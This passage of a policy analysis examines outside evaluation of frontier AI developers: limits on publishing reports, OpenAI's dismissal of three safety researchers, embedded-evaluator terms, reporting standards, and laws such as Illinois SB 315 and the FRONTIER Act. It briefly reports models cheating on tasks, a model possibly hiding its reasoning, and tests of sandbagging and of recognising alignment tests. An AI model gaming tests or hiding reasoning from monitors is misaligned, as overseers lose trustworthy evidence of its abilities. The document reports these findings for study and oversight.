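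Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights only for reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply fully contradicts the account. Anthropic objected that the account did not describe all its talks, but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's denial concerned whole reports, so it is unclear how much it wanted to control within them. Its description of its standard practice is also hard to reconcile with the review of its monitoring, whose summary came out later that month. METR and Redwood worked on that review over the summer and said they expected greater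 transparency in future, so OpenAI's policy may have changed in between.

Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly require this of firms they work with, but most of those firms, unlike evaluators, aren't there to inform the public about the company. If the contract defines confidential information as broadly as OpenAI's published excerpts do, the company can also use it to stop an evaluator from reporting its results.

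Narrower definitions wouldn't prevent every dispute. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, a new training method might be both a commercial advantage and the reason a model has begun to hide its reasoning. The evaluator could probably describe the risk without giving the details of the method, but the developer may think competitors could learn too much even from that description.

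### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also influence a report before anyone writes it, by affecting what its employees feel able to tell the evaluator. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

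Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

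OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to an unspecified "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described, and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

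The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly right. Someone whose job is to brief investigators could easily pass on more than a policy allows, especially if the limits are unclear. Either way, the effect on outside evaluation is bad. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. If OpenAI didn't tell Korbak what he had done wrong, other employees can't learn from his case what they are allowed to say.

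The three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between them and its safety staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. A written rule would be more useful than this general agreement. The contract with an evaluator could list what employees may share, name someone who can quickly decide unclear cases, and protect anyone who shares only what is listed.

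### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI's agreements with its first embedded evaluators came five weeks later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will publish one report on whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's controls, and another on tests, internal use and detection. In a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo said OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable."

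Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". It may say how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can assess those conclusions. A reader who sees a notice in the earlier example needs this information.

Under a separate rule in the agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from reporting one employee's mistake as fact. But evaluators talk to employees partly to hear what the company wouldn't officially confirm. If an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and there are no records of it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

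OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, a condition that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises. Together with the attestation rule, this lets OpenAI decide who speaks to Apollo and which of their unsupported statements are published. Apollo could reduce the problem by publishing how many interviews it requested, how many OpenAI allowed and how many attestations OpenAI declined.

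Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests, due to start in early December. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined.

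A second restriction, which is harder to work around, is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. Readers will learn nothing from its silence about these models, as in the example where the developer blocks all adverse reports. These are also the models for which the public most needs an outsider's view, because nobody else can test them.

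The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise disputes directly with the committee. This is better than reporting only to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. The committee can question those managers, and members who ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known. But the public would have to trust the committee to act on a report the public can't read.

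These terms are better than an unrestricted right of approval. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different conditions for each evaluator, which makes it harder to interpret an evaluator's silence. It would help if every evaluator described its conditions in the same form.

### Four standards for what a report should state

Several groups have proposed what evaluators and developers should disclose. OpenAI published a playbook for outside evaluations in May 2026. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR staff contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, a standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological risks. Audit Cards are an academic proposal.

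| Standard | Whose report it covers | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Outside evaluators' | The claim under test; what the tasks involve; the model, tools and safeguards; the budget; how the evaluator elicited the model's ability; checks for misleading results |
| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators' | The evaluator's independence, its access and how open it can be about the work |
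| STREAM | Developers', on chemical and biological tests | The test's relevance to a threat; how its builders made and scored it; elicitation; the model's results; human or other baselines; how the developer interprets the results |
| Audit Cards | Any evaluator's or developer's | Who did the evaluation, what they tested and how; access and resources; selection and payment; who reviewed the work; the justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout |

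OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is strongest on what can make a score misleading. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Under the playbook, a report should explain which successes the evaluator disqualified and why.

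The number of tokens (small pieces of text) a model may process during a test can matter as much. UK AISI found that raising this limit from 10 million to 100 million in a cyber test improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If a report gave only the score, readers could mistake a lower bound for the model's full ability.

In another of the playbook's examples, Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the samples in the comparison condition. Readers who saw only the correct answers would be more reassured than the full results justify.

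But the playbook doesn't recommend reporting who paid the evaluator, who approved the text or what the developer removed. An evaluator could report every recommended detail and still omit that OpenAI had blocked half of its findings. The playbook also allows technical details to be withheld for security or confidentiality reasons. That exception is reasonable, but a report should disclose any use of it.

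*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. It is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge a test's quality, and it also works as a checklist for developers writing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to compare three developers' reports from spring 2025. STREAM would expose a missing baseline or an unexplained scoring rule in a commissioned test, but it isn't designed to reveal a developer's control over an outside evaluator.

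In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for what they call integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

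Outside evaluators also contributed to the low score for integrity. The reports by METR, UK AISI and Apollo in the sample all got 0 for it. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a 0 means that readers couldn't tell whether the evaluators had a conflict of interest. Practice has since improved, at least in some places. SecureBio used AEF-1 to disclose how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra, and Transluce plans to use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

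A good report needs the technical details in OpenAI's playbook and the working conditions in AEF-1 or an Audit Card. On publication, an evaluator should state at least:

- who saw the draft, and how long before publication
- what the developer had the right to remove, and what kinds of material it did remove
- whether the removals affect the conclusions
- whether the evaluator studied anything, such as an internal model, that it can't report on

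None of these standards gives an evaluator permission to make the disclosures. Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpt, the contract terms are confidential, so an evaluator bound by them would need the company's consent to describe its publication rights. The evaluator is best placed to get that consent before signing, when it can still refuse the work. It could write the description of its conditions first and include in the contract a right to publish that description, even if either side ends the work early.

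## What laws and voluntary commitments require

Almost every arrangement described so far exists because a developer agreed to it. Illinois has passed the first American law to make outside evaluation compulsory, with yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have already promised outside tests of their most capable models. The other laws and pledges either let developers decide whether to be evaluated or regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

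| Instrument | Developers it covers | What an outsider assesses | Who chooses the outsider | What can follow a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The model, for each systemic risk | The developer | Questions from the Commission, then its powers under the AI Act | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Any developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market | Compliance, or systemic risks | The Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines | Enforcement from August 2026 |
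| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance, every year | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | In law; audits from January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Probably nothing compulsory | Not applicable | Not applicable | In law; takes effect January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; they concern auditors | Nothing compulsory | The developer, if it wants an audit | The auditor can lose its official status | Signed September 2026; SB 813's criteria due by January 2028 |
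| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Bill; in committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Whether safeguards are adequate | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The same fines; suspension of the model in an emergency | As above |
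| White House Accord | Six signatories | Whether controls and monitoring work | The developer | Nothing legal | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's duties apply to all five companies whether or not they signed.

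Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The signatory can skip outside testing for a risk if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip outside testing if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

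The first exception will rarely apply to a new flagship model, because a flagship is usually more capable than anything the company has assessed before. The second is easier to abuse, since a developer could offer too little time or insist on approving the report, and then say that no suitable evaluator had accepted. The Code makes this harder by requiring adequate access, information and time, and by having the developer explain why it had no outside evaluator in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

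Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model without relying on an evaluator the developer chose. Its AI Office can do this if the developer's documents leave it unclear whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or by other means, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is closer to a bank examiner's than anything in American law, though the Commission would use it for particular investigations, not for every release.

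### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026. It follows the earlier California and New York laws in most respects, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that, of the three, only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

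Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. It is a real change, but the auditor verifies compliance, presumably in large part with commitments the developer wrote itself, so vague ones would again be easy to meet. The fines are also small. The $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies, and trivial for the largest developers. Bad publicity after a failed audit would probably matter more than the fine.

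Accounts differ on whether New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single independent audit once a developer is large enough. Latham & Watkins finds nothing comparable to the Illinois audit in New York law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares Illinois with the amended RAISE Act, lists the audit among the features Illinois added. The two law firms are more likely to be right, since New York rewrote the act after passing it and the news report may describe an older text. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

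California has started by regulating the auditors. The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, its conflicts of interest and whether it is controlled by the company it assesses. An organisation can charge that company market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

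The law states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Its main incentive to do so is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than the liability protection Scholl objected to, so developers gain less from finding a lenient auditor but also have less reason to pay for an audit at all.

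AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have required auditors to enrol, banned conflicts of interest and let the state handle reports of misconduct. Registration like this helps expose bad auditors, but it doesn't give auditors access to developers.

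### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every large frontier developer to have an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess continuously whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses only internally.

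Both size tests require revenue as well as spending. A company that spent $3 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not be required to have an audit or an assessment, and it wouldn't meet the Illinois revenue test either. That seems a mistake, because much of the concern in 2026 was about models that developers hadn't released.

The next table compares the bill's terms with those of three other instruments.

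| Instrument | Who counts as independent | Access | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A skilled evaluator with good security, free of the developer's control | Adequate model access, information and time | The AI Office, through the developer's own report |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; the fee can't depend on the result | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed, though the developer can restrict notes and copying | Officials and the public, with redactions |
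| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | A licensed organisation independent of the AI industry | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | The government and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted version within 30 days |
| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence on the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | The state sees a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding |
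| White House Accord | "Independent", without a definition | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |

Sending the assessment to the government and the developer at the same time is an important protection because the developer couldn't keep the finished report from the government. The IVO could still show the developer a draft first, as happens in most of the voluntary arrangements. The public version would have to describe what the developer removed and why, and federal officials or participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of excessive redactions. The bill doesn't give the IVO that right, whereas METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions.

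The IVO would accept a developer's risk mitigation if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion but had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, though many people would refuse that gamble. The IVO would also have to estimate the model's economic value, which none of the evaluators in the earlier sections has tried to do.

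After an unfavourable assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to change. The IVO would then have a week to say whether this was enough, and its opinion would go to the government. The bill would fine a developer for refusing access or skipping these steps. It contains no direct fine for openly declining to make the recommended changes, although later regulations could make some of them compulsory.

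If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a fuller finding. The bill offers few options between a written recommendation and an emergency shutdown. Fathom (2026) strongly supports the bill but also wants the government to have tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

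### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord on 29 September. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

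This is a sensible subject for an outside assessment, and more specific than a promise to have models tested. But assessors would judge a monitoring system by what the company intended it to do, so one designed to watch very little could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common auditor or testing method. The signatories promised to meet to develop standards, and the text says "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

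These commitments carry no deadlines or penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) contrasts it with the president's June order, which set up a system, also voluntary, for the government to examine frontier models before release. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at the start of February 2027, 120 days after 4 October.

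### Federal law and the states

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes three attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a ban to a defence bill also failed. The third attempt, a June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have placed a three-year block on state laws on how companies build models. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected it, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

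The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft. Its override of state law is narrower, covering only transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it has no expiry date. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. Despite the word "new", the clause is aimed at existing laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California's registry might survive, since it puts duties on auditors and the clause protects developers.

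OpenAI had asked for something similar in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress copies the state rules into federal law and then stops the states from making their own. Developers would get one set of rules instead of several, but the federal duties would start well after the state ones had ended.

If Congress passed the bill on the last day of 2026, the override would apparently apply at once. Developers would have until the end of 2027 to publish a federal safety framework and retain a compliance auditor. Rules for licensing IVOs would be due in mid-2027. If the first IVO were licensed that October, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to retain an IVO. For most of 2027, the three states couldn't enforce their safety laws and the main federal duties wouldn't yet apply. Delaying the override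 until the federal duties began would avoid this gap.

None of this is close to certain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Until a bill passes both chambers and the president signs it, the state laws stand, and Illinois developers have reason to plan for audits in 2028.

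### Which arrangements would count

A commissioned test that the developer runs itself would not satisfy any of these outside checks. SecureBio's virology test improves Anthropic's evidence, but the EU Code calls for outsiders to conduct the evaluation, and the American audits cover the company's conduct. An auditor could still find the test useful as one of many records.

A test designed by the evaluator fits the EU Code best. METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 was this kind of test, but it covered only one risk and took ten business days, half the minimum the Code gives for most evaluations. Such a test would be irrelevant under Illinois law, because a model's score doesn't show whether the company kept its promises.

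External reviews such as METR's of Anthropic's risk reports don't closely match any of these duties. The reviewers assess an argument, while the EU Code requires model tests and the Illinois audit checks compliance. The reviews most resemble the IVO's assessment of whether safeguards are adequate, but an IVO would need a licence and the right to see records the developer hadn't chosen to include.

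An embedded evaluator could do almost any of these jobs if its agreement allowed it. METR's team at Anthropic would need a wider remit for a full compliance audit, because METR's own proposal for such work is about loss of control, while a safety framework also covers biological weapons and security. To act as an IVO, it would need a licence, but it could subcontract the biology to specialists while remaining responsible for the conclusion. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring almost exactly fits the White House Accord.

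The financial-interest rule in the FRONTIER Act would exclude some candidates. Scale AI, for example, couldn't do Meta's annual audit, because Meta owns 49% of it. It is much less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, because the bill doesn't define a financial interest and plainly allows ordinary fees. The bill also doesn't stop a firm from auditing a framework that relies on tests the firm built.

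### Whether audits should be compulsory

A legal duty would do most to fix the problem of access. Evaluators now negotiate separately with each developer, so a developer with a lot to hide can offer very little. Under a common rule, an auditor who didn't get the necessary records could say that the company was breaking the law, and readers could compare reports on different companies more fairly. A developer also couldn't quietly drop out, as any company could during METR's spring pilot, because people would notice if a required annual report didn't appear.

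Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that outside auditing and disclosure already appealed to both large developers and safety advocates. But the audit clause in Illinois met resistance, including from the technology executives' group TechNet, according to PYMNTS.

The most practical objection is a shortage of auditors. If five very large developers each needed a permanent team of 15, they would need 75 people in total, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff for all of its work. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse because they exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. A law could then push developers towards large consulting firms that know how to run an audit but don't know what to look for in a frontier model.

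Delaying the first audits helps if it gives auditing firms time to hire. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits, and a fixed date gives accounting firms and nonprofits a reason to train people, because they know the work will exist. But California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, so the first organisations California approves may come too late for the first round of Illinois audits.

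The FRONTIER Act makes its ongoing assessments compulsory a year after the government licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on a client. Linking the requirement to the supply of IVOs is a good idea, but one small IVO would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer. The bill also orders a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, which might reveal the problem but wouldn't solve it. It would be safer to start the assessments when the licensed IVOs could together serve all the covered companies, and to set a latest start date in case they never could.

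Nobody has a reliable way to certify that a model's risk is acceptable, and Cotra is right that standards written now could be poor. This is a stronger argument against requiring auditors to make that judgement than against requiring companies to give them access. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it had promised to run before a release, or whether anyone read the alerts from its monitoring system. Illinois mostly requires checks like these. A law could start with them and add judgements about adequacy as the methods improve.

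One weakness of compliance work is that companies learn to satisfy the checklist. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it avoids fixed technical rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that it licenses organisations (IVOs) to judge each framework instead of writing detailed standards into law. Organisations applying for a licence would propose their own methods. The government would revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the fault.

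Fathom expects this to create a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But catastrophes are too rare to reveal quickly which IVOs are bad. If an IVO's lenient assessments left a 1% chance of disaster each year, it would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through ten years without one, and developers might prefer it the whole time. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which should attract more firms but remove another reason for them to be careful.

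A less noticed clause lets the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, and this would probably do more to keep IVOs honest. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do the extra assessment, which would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require these assessments, so their effect would depend on whether officials had the money and the will to order them regularly.
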